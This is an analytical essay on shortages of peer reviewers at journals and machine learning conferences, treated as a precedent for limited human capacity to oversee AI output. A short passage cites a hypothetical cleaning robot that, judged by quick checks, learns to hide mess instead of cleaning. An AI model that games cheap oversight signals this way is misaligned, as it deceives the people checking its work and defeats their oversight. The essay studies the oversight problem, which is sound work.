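# Reviewer shortages in scientific peer review as a precedent for scarce expert oversight of AI

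## What peer review does and why it is compared with oversight of AI

In peer review, other researchers check a research paper before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it. This depends on people who know a subject well enough to judge new work in it and are willing to spend the time. In many fields, the amount of research is growing faster than the supply of such people. Developers of artificial intelligence need similar people to judge what an AI system produces when the developers train it, test it or let it act. Journals and conferences have been short of reviewers for years. Researchers have measured some of the effects, so peer review may give some indication of what happens when there are too few people to check AI output.

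### Review at a journal

A journal editor looks at each new manuscript and can reject it without asking anyone else (a desk rejection). If the manuscript looks promising, the editor invites researchers who know the topic to review it. The reviewers judge the quality of the work and suggest improvements, but the editor decides. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) write in *A billion-dollar donation* that a manuscript typically goes through several rounds of review before acceptance, with two or more reviewers in each. They roughly estimate that, out of every 100 manuscripts, editors reject 45 at the desk and 25 after review, and accept 30.

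Editors also find the reviewers. Aczel and colleagues note that editors traditionally look for world experts on a topic and rely heavily on senior researchers, partly because these are the people they already know.

### Review at a machine learning conference

Machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI, publishes much of its work at annual conferences, and these run on a different clock. A journal editor recruits reviewers one paper at a time, all year round. Conference organisers receive every paper at one deadline and need all the reviews a few weeks later. So they recruit a large program committee in advance, often from among the people who submit papers, and share out the papers among its members. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviewers of a group of papers, recommends decisions to the program chairs, who have the last word. At the 2026 conference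 of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a program committee of 28,000 gave each of 22,977 papers at least two human reviews, as Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

The chairs of ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, say in a post on their policies for 2027 that reviewers judge a paper's correctness and significance. Correctness means that the paper gives convincing evidence for its main claims, and significance means that the finding is new, unexpected and important. The chairs regard correctness as mostly objective, though verifying it can take a huge amount of work, and significance as entirely subjective. A reviewer who is short of time can form a view of a paper's significance from the abstract and introduction, but can't confirm a proof or an experiment that way.

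The verdict also matters well beyond the conference. The ICLR chairs point out that it helps researchers choose what to read, gives outsiders some reason to trust a result they can't assess themselves, and helps institutions decide who gets jobs, tenure and grant money. Few of the people who rely on the verdict will see how carefully the reviewers read the paper.

Almost nobody pays for this work. Aczel and colleagues found only small exceptions, such as medical journals that pay statistical reviewers and finance journals that pay for quick reports. Universities seem to expect their staff to review, but Aczel and colleagues knew of none with an explicit policy on how much time to spend on it. Tennant and Ross-Hellauer (2020), in *The limitations to our understanding of peer review*, describe reviewing as almost always voluntary and say that universities systematically undervalue it. According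 to Verma, early-career researchers, who are already overburdened, do much of it. In an ordinary labour market, a shortage raises wages until more people come forward, but peer review is mostly unpaid, so editors and chairs have to rely on goodwill, reputation and, increasingly, rules.

### How many hours it takes

Researchers spend well over 100 million hours a year reviewing for journals. Aczel and colleagues based this estimate on the 4.7 million articles that the database Dimensions lists for 2020. They assumed that 55% of the manuscripts sent to reviewers are published, which implies that reviewers also read 3.8 million that journals rejected. Three reviews for each published article and two for each rejected one make 21.8 million reviews. At six hours each, the total is about 130.8 million hours. That equals the full-time work of about 74,000 people, assuming an American working year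 of 1,767 hours. The time of American reviewers alone was worth about $1.5 billion in salaries.

Only the number of published articles was counted, and the rest of the estimate is assumption. The rule of three reviews and two comes from Publons, a service that records reviewing, which based it on general knowledge of the industry. The figure of six hours per review is based on surveys in which reviewers reported averages between 5 and 8.5 hours, which would put the total between 109 and 185 million hours. *The political economy of academic publishing*, which surveyed Austrian social scientists, found 7.35 hours per review, so six looks cautious. The estimate also leaves out editors' time. It is good enough to show the scale, but it describes a year before authors widely used language models, the AI systems that write and analyse text.

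### Where AI developers use expert judgement

Expert oversight of AI means that qualified people judge AI output to train a model, test it or approve what it does.

The most familiar case is training. After a language model has learned from a large amount of text, its developers refine it using human preferences. Annotators read several answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer, on criteria such as accuracy and safety, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like those. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, needed only about 50,000 comparisons, according to *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022), an essay defending OpenAI's plan for making AI systems do what people intend. Developers can pay crowd annotators by the task to compare two restaurant recommendations, but they need a mathematician to judge which of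 two proofs is sound.

Developers also test their models, and some tests need human graders. Software can mark a multiple-choice exam, but it is much harder to grade a book summary or a long piece of computer code, two examples from *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of research on making AI systems follow human intentions. The graders need testing as well. Leike describes researchers deliberately making some of a model's answers worse and measuring whether people notice, much the same method as planting errors in a manuscript to see what reviewers catch.

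A person may also have to approve the work of an AI agent before it takes effect. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task of many steps by itself, such as changing a company's software. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be overseen by people who can monitor them and detect and deal with anomalies. Such rules rest on the assumption that reviewers can still scrutinise what they approve, however much of it there is, as Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on limiting the flow of work to human reviewers.

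Overseeing AI is most like peer review when the AI's output is itself research, and the two jobs are then nearly the same. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, considers AI systems that would do AI safety research, and takes as the baseline that people evaluate the results the way they evaluate a colleague's work.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a robot that cleans an office. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy a person would be after inspecting the room for a few hours, but nobody has hours to spend on every training example. They rely instead on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that learns from those may do well by hiding the mess. The paper calls the problem of working within a "limited oversight budget" scalable oversight, a name researchers still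 use, and proposes combining a few careful evaluations with many quick, approximate ones. Its discussion of the problem doesn't mention peer review, but an editor who judges a manuscript by its author's reputation because there is no time to check the statistics makes a similar compromise.

### The argument from precedent

The case for treating peer review as a precedent comes down to four premises:

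1. Output grows quickly.
2. Checking that output needs qualified people, who are scarce.
3. The number of these people, and their willingness to check, grow more slowly than the output.
4. When the demand for checking exceeds the supply, the quality of checking falls before the volume of output does.

If all four hold for AI output as well as for research papers, human oversight of AI will become less careful as people use AI more, though it may look much the same from outside.

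Submission counts leave little doubt that the output of research papers is growing quickly. AAAI received roughly twice as many papers for 2026 as for the year before.

The premise that checking needs scarce people is an empirical claim, and it would be false if novices or machines could do the work. The ICLR chairs treat it as almost self-evident, writing that the trouble with expert review is that it "requires a lot of experts". *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Brodeur and colleagues that supports the premise. In it, 103 teams assessed whether published research could be reproduced. Human teams scored 94%, human teams with AI assistance 91%, and AI-led teams about 37%. AI systems are improving fast, so this premise is probably the least secure of the four in the long run.

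The simple mechanism behind the third premise is that becoming a competent reviewer takes years, while writing a first paper takes much less time. The ICLR chairs argue that in a stable field the number of qualified reviewers should settle at a level that covers the papers, but that a field with many more newcomers than experts may have too few reviewers. They add that much of machine learning's growth came before AI tools could do any substantial part of the research. Reviewing has not become much quicker either. Aczel and colleagues compare it to a live concert, which takes as many hours of labour as it did a century ago, while most other things have become cheaper to produce. Data on reviewer numbers and on how often researchers accept invitations to review can show how large the shortage is.

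The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which is also the most open to dispute, because a shortage of reviewers can affect things other than quality. A journal can let manuscripts wait, and Aczel and colleagues say that journal review is taking longer and longer. A conference with a fixed date can't do that, so it has to give each reviewer more papers, recruit less experienced reviewers or limit submissions. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, doubts that there are enough human reviewers to handle the present surge in submissions without some dip in quality. She adds that such a dip could reinforce itself, because noisier decisions give sloppy papers a better chance of being accepted, which leads more people to submit them.

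Two formal models work out what happens if the volume of items to review isn't reduced. Naito multiplies the number of items, V, by the reviewer time each needs, L, and compares this load with the reviewer time available, C. Careful review of everything is possible only while V × L ≤ C. If the load grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity by a constant amount, the load must eventually exceed capacity. With the load growing at 30% a year, doubling an otherwise fixed capacity postpones the shortfall by only 2.6 years.

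You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, ask how much accuracy a venue loses along the way. Suppose reviewers have the capacity to check a fraction q of the claims properly and judge the rest by cheap signals, which add random error to a paper's true value. Let r be the variance of that error divided by the variance in true value across papers. The correlation between scores and true value is then

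ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r).

With r = 1, the correlation is 1 when reviewers check everything, 0.89 when they check half and 0.80 when they check a quarter. A venue's scores would therefore still look respectable if reviewers stopped checking half of its papers. However, the formula probably overstates the correlation, because it treats every score as a blend of checking and guessing, whereas the authors describe a process in which each paper either gets a proper check or doesn't. To match that process, (1 − q)² should be (1 − q), which lowers the correlation at one half to 0.82.

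Both models assume that volume rises, so neither is evidence that quality falls first. Naito's evidence comes from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, which are less valid on average. Comparable evidence in peer review would come from studies that give the same papers to two independent committees, or that plant errors in manuscripts and count how many the reviewers find.

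### Who makes the comparison

Few writers on AI state the argument in this form, and its prediction about AI oversight is an inference. Naito comes closest, grouping peer review, patent examination and court filings as cases where human review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity. But he limits the group to settings where errors can do severe harm, no mechanical check exists, people are held accountable for errors that are discovered, and anyone may submit. An AI company that decides how many answers to send to its annotators doesn't obviously meet the last condition. Naito also describes his capacity constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

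Others in AI safety are encouraged by how scientists judge one another's work. Carlsmith worries about safety research having to wait for "slow, scarce humans", but he thinks humanity has a fairly good record of evaluating ordinary science. He credits that record largely to experiments and formal methods, which can expose a mistake long after reviewers have missed it. The record therefore provides little evidence of how well review before publication copes with overload.

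Leike uses peer review directly as evidence that judging work is easier than producing it. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Reviewing therefore adds little more than 1% to the time spent on a paper. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions. This is only somewhat better than chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5%. Leike's comparison also assumes that humans write the papers. If an AI system can produce a plausible paper in an afternoon, reviewing it takes more time than writing it, and the same people still have to do the reviewing.

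## Why journals must send more invitations for each review

Before anyone can spend six hours on a manuscript, an editor has to find a person willing to do it. How many people the editor has to ask depends on the invitation acceptance rate, which is the share of requests to review that researchers accept:

invitations needed per review = 1 / invitation acceptance rate

The largest set of figures comes from ScholarOne Manuscripts, a program that journals use to receive manuscripts and invite reviewers. It handles about one in four of the world's scholarly articles. In 2018 researchers accepted 43% of its invitations, so an editor needed to send 1/0.43, or 2.3, invitations for each reviewer who accepted. By 2025 they accepted 22%, and an editor needed to send 4.5. The percentages appear in *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), a summary by NISO, an American standards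 body, of a report by Silverchair, the company that owns and sells ScholarOne. NISO dates the 22% to 2024, but this paragraph uses 2025 because the data run to that year and Silverchair (2026) gives the matching 4.5 invitations as the current figure.

The number of invitations needed per review rises faster as the acceptance rate falls, because the rate is in the denominator. A fall from 50% to 40% adds half an invitation per review, while a fall from 20% to 10% adds five. The journal *Cyberpsychology* is near the bottom of that range. According to its *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* (2026), its editors sent 2,113 requests for the 100 manuscripts they put out to review, or 21 per manuscript. Of the people they asked, 58% ignored the request and 29% declined. The year before, they sent 27 requests per manuscript.

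The formula counts people who agree to review, but some of them never send a review. At *Cyberpsychology*, 14% of those who accepted sent nothing, which raised the number of requests to about eight for each review received. The number of requests per delivered review is one divided by the product of the acceptance rate and the share of accepted reviews that arrive.

Silverchair calculates that for every 100 invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer. If 22 of the 100 accept, that is more than 18 days of waiting for each reviewer found, although some waits overlap when an editor invites several people at once.

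### Twice the invitations, about the same number of reviews

NISO says only that the number of invitations rose by "over 100%" from 2018. If it exactly doubled while the acceptance rate went from 43% to 22%, the number of accepted invitations changed by a factor of

2 × (22 / 43) = 1.02.

Editors sent twice as many requests and received about 2% more acceptances. ScholarOne's pool of reviewers grew by 54% over the period, so the number of accepted reviews per person in the pool fell by about a third. These estimates assume that invitations exactly doubled, but the reported increase was "over 100%". If invitations rose by 150%, acceptances rose by 28%. Invitations would have had to triple for acceptances to grow as fast as the pool.

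In these data, the reviewer pool kept up with output reasonably well while willingness to review fell, so the part of the argument from precedent that concerns the number of reviewers looks weak. Jisc (2026), the British body that runs digital services for universities, reports from a joint study with the publisher Elsevier that the world's output of articles has grown by an average of 5.1% a year for half a century. Seven years at that rate add 42%, less than the growth of the reviewer pool. This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because submissions have grown faster than published articles, as Jisc also found, and reviewers have to read many manuscripts that no journal publishes. Also, if the pool includes everyone an editor has invited, it grows whenever editors invite a wider range of people, whether or not the newcomers are qualified or likely to agree.

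### Older records and single journals

The decline began well before 2018. Publons' *Global State of Peer Review* (2018) combined a survey of 11,800 researchers with records from Publons and ScholarOne, so it partly covers earlier years of the same data. According to a summary by the European Association of Science Editors (EASE, 2018), the acceptance rate fell from about 54% in 2013 to 44% in 2017, while invitations grew by 9.8% a year. Together these figures imply about 18% more acceptances over four years, so sending more invitations still produced noticeably more reviews at that time.

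Chemistry World reported that editors needed 1.9 invitations for each completed review in 2013 and 2.4 in 2017, and that Publons forecast 3.6 by 2025 if the trend continued. The actual figure was 4.5, and the forecast was probably too low by even more than that suggests, because 4.5 matches the rate at which people agreed to review, and some of them will not have finished.

*Recruitment of reviewers is becoming harder at some journals* (Fox, Albert and Vines, 2017) examined invitations to review ordinary research papers at six ecology and evolution journals from 2003 to 2015. At four of the journals, the share of invitations that led to a submitted review fell from an average of 56% to 37%, so the number of invitations needed for each review rose from 1.8 to 2.7. The other two, *Evolution* and *Methods in Ecology and Evolution*, showed no decline, though the study had fewer years of data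 for them. Most of the fall at the four journals came from people replying to say no. Among those who replied, the share who agreed to review dropped from 66% to 46%, while the share who replied at all fell only a little.

One of the few detailed records that reach the present comes from *PRiMER*, a journal of medical education research. *Reviewer Engagement Trends at a Journal* (Morley, Prunuske and colleagues, 2025) tracks 2,951 invitations to review 459 manuscripts from 2017 to July 2025. Acceptance rose from 45% to a peak of 56% in 2020, then fell to 36% in 2024 and 39% in 2025. Of the reviewers who accepted, 89% delivered a review in 2021 but only 76% did in 2025. The journal therefore now needs about 3.4 invitations for each finished review, more than the 2.6 implied by the acceptance rate alone. The downward trend remained after the analysis controlled for who the reviewers were, so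 it is unlikely that the journal had simply begun to ask less willing people. However, the journal is small and its editors ran the study.

Some journals saw no decline. Researchers accepted 77% of the 24,766 invitations that the surgical journal *Diseases of the Colon & Rectum* sent from 2016 to 2021, with no substantial change over that period, its editor reported (Galandiuk, in *Trends in and Reasons for Peer Reviewers Declining Invitations to Review*). Zupanc (2023), in *It is becoming increasingly difficult to find reviewers*, also found no trend at the *Journal of Comparative Physiology A* between 2014 and 2021. Its editors sent between 3.0 and 4.1 invitations per submission each year, and at least 95% of the people who agreed to review delivered a review.

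| Record | What it counts | Earlier rate | Later rate | Invitations for one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues, the four declining journals | reviews submitted | 56% (2003) | 37% (2015) | 1.8, then 2.7 |
| EASE on Publons | acceptances | 54% (2013) | 44% (2017) | 1.9, then 2.3 |
| NISO on ScholarOne | acceptances | 43% (2018) | 22% (2025) | 2.3, then 4.5 |
| Morley and colleagues, *PRiMER* | acceptances | 45% (2017) | 39% (2025) | 2.2, then 2.6 |
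| Galandiuk, surgical journal | acceptances | 77% (2016–2021) | little change | 1.3 |

The two journals that held steady are evidence against a universal decline, but both records stop in 2021. Silverchair's *The Future of Peer Review Report* (2025) says that the rates at which people accepted, declined and ignored invitations began to shift in 2020 and have shifted further every year since. *PRiMER*'s best year was also 2020. Records ending in 2021 would therefore miss most of the recent fall, so they don't show that reviewers at either journal are as willing now as they were then.

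Editors at the steady journals also mostly write to reviewers themselves. The editor-in-chief of the surgical journal sent 70% of its invitations, and Zupanc says that many of the people his journal invites know the editors and have published in it. Editorial assistants sent the invitations at three of the four declining journals that Fox and colleagues studied, while editors sent their own at the two steady ones. This suggests that personal invitations help, but they tend to go together with small communities, so records like these can't separate their effects. Fox and colleagues add that the steady journals in their sample published more work on evolution and genetics, and the declining ones more ecology.

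### Why researchers say no

Most of the direct evidence on why people decline to review comes from their own explanations. Researchers in the Publons survey said they declined because they already had a large workload (42%) or because the article was outside their area, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *What a New Publons Report on Peer Review Says About Diversity* (2018). Galandiuk kept 516 emails from people who declined. The writer gave no reason in 41% of them and was busy with other commitments in 34%. An editor can't tell whether a "busy" person is occupied with other reviews or with something else. People who ignore an invitation, now the majority at a journal like *Cyberpsychology*, give no reason.

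Fox and colleagues tested and mostly rejected editors' usual explanation, reviewer fatigue, which is the idea that journals ask the same people too often. The six journals sent many more invitations in total, but they spread them over more people, and the average number per person showed no consistent rise. Across the five journals that share a reviewer database, 68% of the people invited in a given year received just one invitation. People whom a journal asked more often did agree less often, 56% of the time if it asked once in a year and 40% if it asked six times. But when Fox and colleagues removed everyone with more than one invitation from a journal in the same year, the decline over time was about as steep.

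This test misses requests from other journals, so a researcher who gets one request from each of thirty journals appears rarely invited in each one's records. Fox and colleagues reply that more journals should have much the same effect as more submissions at each journal, which their six journals had handled by finding new reviewers. This argument holds only if the other journals also widened their pools. The ScholarOne figures, which cover far more journals, imply that invitations per reviewer did rise. If invitations doubled while the pool grew by 54%, each person in the pool received about 30% more invitations on average.

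A 30% increase in requests seems unlikely to halve the acceptance rate if researchers respond as they did in the ecology journals, where the acceptance rate was less than a third lower when there were six times as many requests. However, the average could hide a much heavier load on a few people. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026), computational biologist Stephen Turner writes that he reviewed 13 manuscripts in six months for one journal alone, while turning down more requests than ever.

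The growth in the number of journals also adds to the load. When a journal rejects a paper, the authors usually send it to another, whose editor starts looking for reviewers from scratch. Moreno (2026), who edits the *Journal of Complex Networks*, points out in *Peer Review at Capacity* that the earlier reports are often lost, so new reviewers repeat part of the earlier assessment. Each additional journal gives authors another place to send a rejected paper, and adds another editor who can't see how many requests a researcher has already had that month.

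Poor matching wastes invitations, because researchers will and should decline papers outside their field, however willing they are to review. Moreno finds poor matches especially hard to avoid in interdisciplinary work, where one paper may combine network theory, statistical physics and computer science, and no single reviewer can judge all of it. Poor matching probably explains part of the refusal rate. Showing that it explains the rise in that rate is harder, because that would mean editors had become worse at choosing reviewers. This could happen if they have run out of people they know and rely more on databases, but none of the long-term records tracks how well invitations match reviewers' expertise.

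The lack of pay and recognition is another common explanation. Of the researchers Publons surveyed, 84% thought institutions should recognise reviewing more explicitly. Pellicori, in *The Growing Demand for Peer Review*, quotes a colleague who turned down his invitation: "Researchers cannot continue to work for free." But researchers also reviewed for free in 2003, when more than half of the invitations at the four ecology journals led to a review. Low reward therefore can't explain a decline by itself, though it does explain why researchers cut reviewing first when something else takes up more of their time. Fox and colleagues suggest that administration and grant writing may be taking up that time, since applicants to the US National Science Foundation have to write more proposals for each success. They also mention growing anger at commercial publishers as a possible cause, but they didn't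 measure either.

Publishers may have made the problem slightly worse by rushing reviewers. The average time reviewers took fell by almost a day between 2013 and 2017, and Chemistry World notes that stricter deadlines could be one reason fewer researchers agree to review.

Submissions have also jumped recently. ScholarOne journals received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before, according to ScholarOne's general manager (Dahl (2026), in *Is Growth Always Good News*). Submissions rose 81% at the smallest journals, which had received fewer than 15 a quarter, and 20% at those with more than 1,500. Dahl can't tell from the data how much of the increase is legitimate research and how much is low-effort writing with AI. He argues that insecure funding and careers lead researchers to submit more and review less.

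This surge came too late to cause a decline that ended in 2025, but it shows how the low acceptance rate now affects journals. If the number of accepted reviews stays flat and journals send a third more manuscripts to reviewers, each manuscript gets a quarter fewer reviews. Editors can prevent that by rejecting more papers without review, and many do. *Cyberpsychology* received 55% more submissions in 2025 but sent only 8% more to reviewers. One journal returned Turner's own manuscript unreviewed because it had more submissions than it could review.

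### Too few reviewers or badly used ones

Some researchers deny that science has a shortage of reviewers. *The Global Burden of Journal Peer Review in the Biomedical Literature* (Kovanis et al., 2016) compared how many reviews biomedical journals need with how many biomedical authors could supply. It started from the 1.1 million articles that the MEDLINE database indexed in 2015, then added manuscripts that no journal published, resubmissions after rejection and second rounds of review. The total came to 9 million reviews, the work of about 1.8 million reviewers.

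They estimated the supply of reviewers by counting authors. Supply exceeded demand by 249% if everyone who had co-authored a paper that year counted as a potential reviewer. The surplus was 15% if only the first and last authors counted, who are usually the person who did most of the work and the person who led it. Two definitions in between gave surpluses of 64% and 234%. If the work had been shared equally, each researcher would have done between 1.4 and 4.2 reviews a year.

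The work isn't shared equally. Kovanis and colleagues estimated that 20% of researchers did between 69% and 94% of the reviews. The higher figure comes from wider definitions of the pool of researchers, which include more people who review nothing. Among those who did review, the busiest 5% supplied 30% of the hours. Petchey, Fox and Haddon (2014), in *Imbalance in Individual Researcher's Peer Review Activities*, compared the reviewing researchers did for four ecology journals with the reviewing their own submissions required, and found a milder imbalance. Depending on the assumptions, between 20% and 52% of researchers did less than half their share, and between 12% and 44% did more than twice their share.

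The surplus depends on a generous assumption. Kovanis and colleagues took the distribution of reviews among Publons users and applied it to every potential reviewer, which works out at about five reviews a year each. If all potential reviewers, including those who don't review now, did half as many, there would be a shortage under the two narrower definitions. When the study instead used the distribution from a single journal, *Nature Materials*, demand exceeded supply by 120% under the narrowest definition, though Kovanis and colleagues regard that case as extreme because people review for more than one journal. They also acknowledge that they counted potential reviewers without accounting for expertise, and a spare cardiologist is no help to an editor who needs a reviewer for a paper on a rare cancer. The study shows that enough people publish to cover the reviewing in principle, but not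 that editors could get them to do it.

Where reviewers live is better evidence of unused capacity. Researchers in established regions such as the United States wrote nearly two-thirds of the reviews in the Publons data, and EASE reports that editors invited people from their own regions more often than chance would predict. Yet researchers in emerging regions accepted invitations more readily and finished reviews sooner, according to Social Science Space (2018). The supply has since shifted further toward emerging regions. Between 2018 and 2024, according to Silverchair's 2025 report, reviewers' output grew by 93% in South Asia and 80% in Southeast Asia, and shrank slightly in Western Europe and the Americas.

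Silverchair concludes that journals have a "targeting problem" as well as a problem of motivation. The methods that editors use most to find reviewers have the lowest acceptance rates, and an existing relationship with the reviewer works best. Silverchair sells the software through which editors find and invite reviewers, so it has a commercial reason to prefer a diagnosis that software could fix, although the finding that personal contacts work better than databases does little to promote its product. Editors presumably turn to a database when they know nobody suitable, so databases may do worse partly because they are used for the manuscripts for which reviewers are hardest to find.

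Moreno mostly agrees that the problem is distribution, incentives and matching rather than an absolute lack of people. He describes reviewers as a network in which invitations keep going to a few visible, reliable researchers. As their load grows, they respond less, editors search for longer, and the overload spreads. This is in tension with Silverchair's best method, because editors who rely on relationships will keep going back to the same dependable people. To spread the work, they have to invite strangers, who are more likely to decline.

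The solution is to build relationships with people who review little now, as Silverchair recommends for Southeast Asia, but this takes editors' time. Dahl considers the strain on editors more acute than the shortage of reviewers. The journals whose submissions are growing fastest also have part-time editors, volunteer boards and hardly any administrative staff.

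## Submission growth and reviewer workload at machine learning conferences

Journal editors have to persuade each reviewer separately, while machine learning conferences can also require people who submit papers to review. This has let conferences add reviewers much faster than journals, but conference submissions are also growing faster.

NeurIPS received 9,467 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*. Submissions grew by an average of 18% a year over that period, but by 38% in the final year, from the 15,671 listed for 2024 in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for redesigning conference review, gives a figure of about 92,000 reviews for NeurIPS 2026 but doesn't give the number of papers. That would be about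 23,000 papers at four reviews each, or almost 31,000 at three.

Submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) nearly quadrupled, from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Over the same three years, submissions to CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, roughly doubled to 6,730. Verma puts submissions to AAAI's 2026 conference at nearly 29,000.

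Submissions have grown fastest at ICLR, which received 7,262 papers for 2024, 11,603 for 2025 and 19,525 for 2026. The reported number for 2027 is 55,972, nearly three times the 2026 total.

That last figure, 55,972, is much less certain than the others. It comes from a table that the AI researcher Denny Zhou posted on social media, which Hiemstra (2026) reposted as a screenshot on October 8 and rounded up to 60,000. *Change the Funnel* cites a press report that submissions "look set to exceed 60,000". ICLR's chairs haven't confirmed either number. The two may differ because ICLR's call for papers set the deadline for abstracts on September 18 and the deadline for full papers a week later, and some authors who register an abstract never finish the paper. Zhou posted the table after both deadlines, so it could be a count of full papers, but this isn't clear from the post. If many of the 55,972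 were abstracts without papers, the calculations below overstate the reviewing work.

### How many reviews each reviewer writes

Reviewer load is the number of reviews each reviewer must write in one round:

reviewer load = submissions × reviews per submission / reviewers

ICLR's retrospective on its 2026 round reports 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, an average of 3.9 per submission and 4.2 per reviewer.

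At 3.9 reviews each, 55,972 submissions would need about 218,000 reviews. The 2026 reviewers would have had to write 12 each, or ICLR would have needed about 52,000 reviewers to keep the load at 4.2 reviews each. *Change the Funnel* allows two hours for a proper review, and Leike's estimate for NeurIPS was three, so 12 reviews would take 24 to 36 hours. ICLR planned to release the reviews on November 5, less than six weeks after the full-paper deadline, and the chairs also had to assign the papers in that time.

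*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out that ICLR's fact sheet for 2026 lists 21,674 reviewers, about 3,600 more than the retrospective does. The longer list probably includes people who signed up but wrote no reviews. If everyone on it is counted, the load per reviewer was 3.5 in 2026 and would have been 10 in 2027.

Most conferences publish only the longer kind of list, so those lists are the best way to compare years. The table shows submissions per listed reviewer. Multiplying that figure by the number of reviews each paper receives gives the load. The table also includes ACL Rolling Review, a shared service that reviews papers several times a year for language technology conferences. Its figures come from the service's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026).

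| Round | Submissions | Listed reviewers | Submissions per reviewer | Submissions per area chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 7,262 | 8,950 | 0.81 | 11.6 |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | 0.63 | 14.1 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 21,674 | 0.90 | – |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 15,671 | 13,640 | 1.15 | 11.2 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1.05 | 13.0 |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 17,886 | 1.38 | 14.3 |
| ACL Rolling Review, January 2026 | 10,518 | 8,633 | 1.22 | 7.4 |
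| ACL Rolling Review, May 2026 | 17,087 | 10,636 | 1.61 | 12.0 |

Until 2025, the supply of reviewers kept up with submissions, at least by headcount. ICLR doubled its reviewer list in a year when submissions grew by 60%, and NeurIPS also added reviewers faster than papers. AAAI tripled its program committee for 2026 while submissions doubled. AISTATS, a smaller conference on AI and statistics, recruited so many reviewers for 2026 that some received no papers (AISTATS, 2025).

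The balance between submissions and reviewers changed in 2026, when ICLR's submissions grew by 68% and its list of reviewers by only 18%. At ACL Rolling Review, submissions rose by 62% between January and May while the reviewer pool grew by 23%, so the load per reviewer increased by about a third if each paper received as many reviews as before. Some of that jump is seasonal, because authors time their papers for particular conferences, and the organisers ask them to use quieter cycles. Still, the organisers had to increase assignments after the deadline. They told reviewers that they couldn't reduce anyone's load because no one would volunteer to take over the work, and offered to waive the usual penalty for authors who preferred to withdraw their papers.

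Area chairs are harder to add than reviewers. ACL Rolling Review had only nine more area chairs in May than in January, but 6,569 more papers. At ICLR and NeurIPS, submissions per area chair rose even in 2025, when submissions per reviewer fell. The blog post *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* describes an area chair who received 16 papers, more than at any previous conference, and had to find time for them on working days and weekends. A conference can recruit reviewers who have published once, but an area chair has to be able to judge the reviewers. The premise that the number of qualified people grows more slowly than output therefore holds better for senior researchers than for reviewers in general.

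These ratios don't show how the work was divided among reviewers. *Winning Reviews* cautions that showing any particular reviewer received more papers would take records of assignments and hours, not just total counts.

### How reciprocal reviewing works and where it fails

Reciprocal reviewing requires people who submit papers to also review. According to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, each paper submitted to ICML 2026 had to nominate a qualified author as a reviewer, and anyone with four or more papers had to review or serve in a more senior role. Authors could apply for exemptions (ICML, 2026). The conference still had some reviewer shortages, and Kim and colleagues report that area chairs brought in 486 reviewers for the main track after reviewing had begun.

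The attraction of the rule is that the pool grows with the number of papers. Suppose each paper needs k reviews, a share u of papers has no author who can review, and each reviewing author covers m papers of their own on average. If the conference recruits nobody else, then

reviewer load = k × m / (1 − u).

In this formula, the load per reviewer doesn't depend on the number of submissions. If every paper supplies one reviewer, each reviewer writes as many reviews at a conference with 50,000 papers as at one with 5,000. If each paper received 3.9 reviews, as at ICLR, and four-fifths of papers supplied one reviewer each while the rest supplied none, the load would be 4.9 reviews per reviewer.

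The rule fails when u, the share of papers that bring no reviewer, or m, the number of papers per reviewer, rises. Either can rise while submissions grow. If newcomers write the extra papers, u rises because newcomers aren't yet qualified to review. If established researchers each write more papers, m rises because each researcher can be counted as a new reviewer only once. If 40% of papers brought no reviewer and each reviewer was counted for two papers, the load would be 13 reviews per reviewer.

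At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, according to the ICLR chairs' post on their policies for 2027. The chairs compared author lists with the final committee, so the figure probably includes some papers by people who were qualified to review but didn't. About 15% of the papers without an author on the committee had a single author, and about 40% had an author who submitted several such papers. The chairs desk-rejected a quarter of them. Those that went to full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee, though the chairs stress that many were excellent.

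By these numbers, about 980 papers (a quarter of 20% of 19,525) would have been desk-rejected, but the retrospective reports only 779 desk rejections for the whole conference. The chairs may have started from a larger total that included papers in the wrong format. Either way, the main problem is that other papers' authors, or volunteers, had to review the remaining three-quarters of the group. The chairs expected the share of such papers to be much higher for 2027, and limited how many of them a person could submit.

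ICLR's author guidelines for 2027 require each submission to have at least one qualified author who registers to review at least three papers. Authors qualify if they have published at one of the field's main conferences or journals. Everyone with three or more submissions must review at least six papers. Submissions with no qualified author are exempt.

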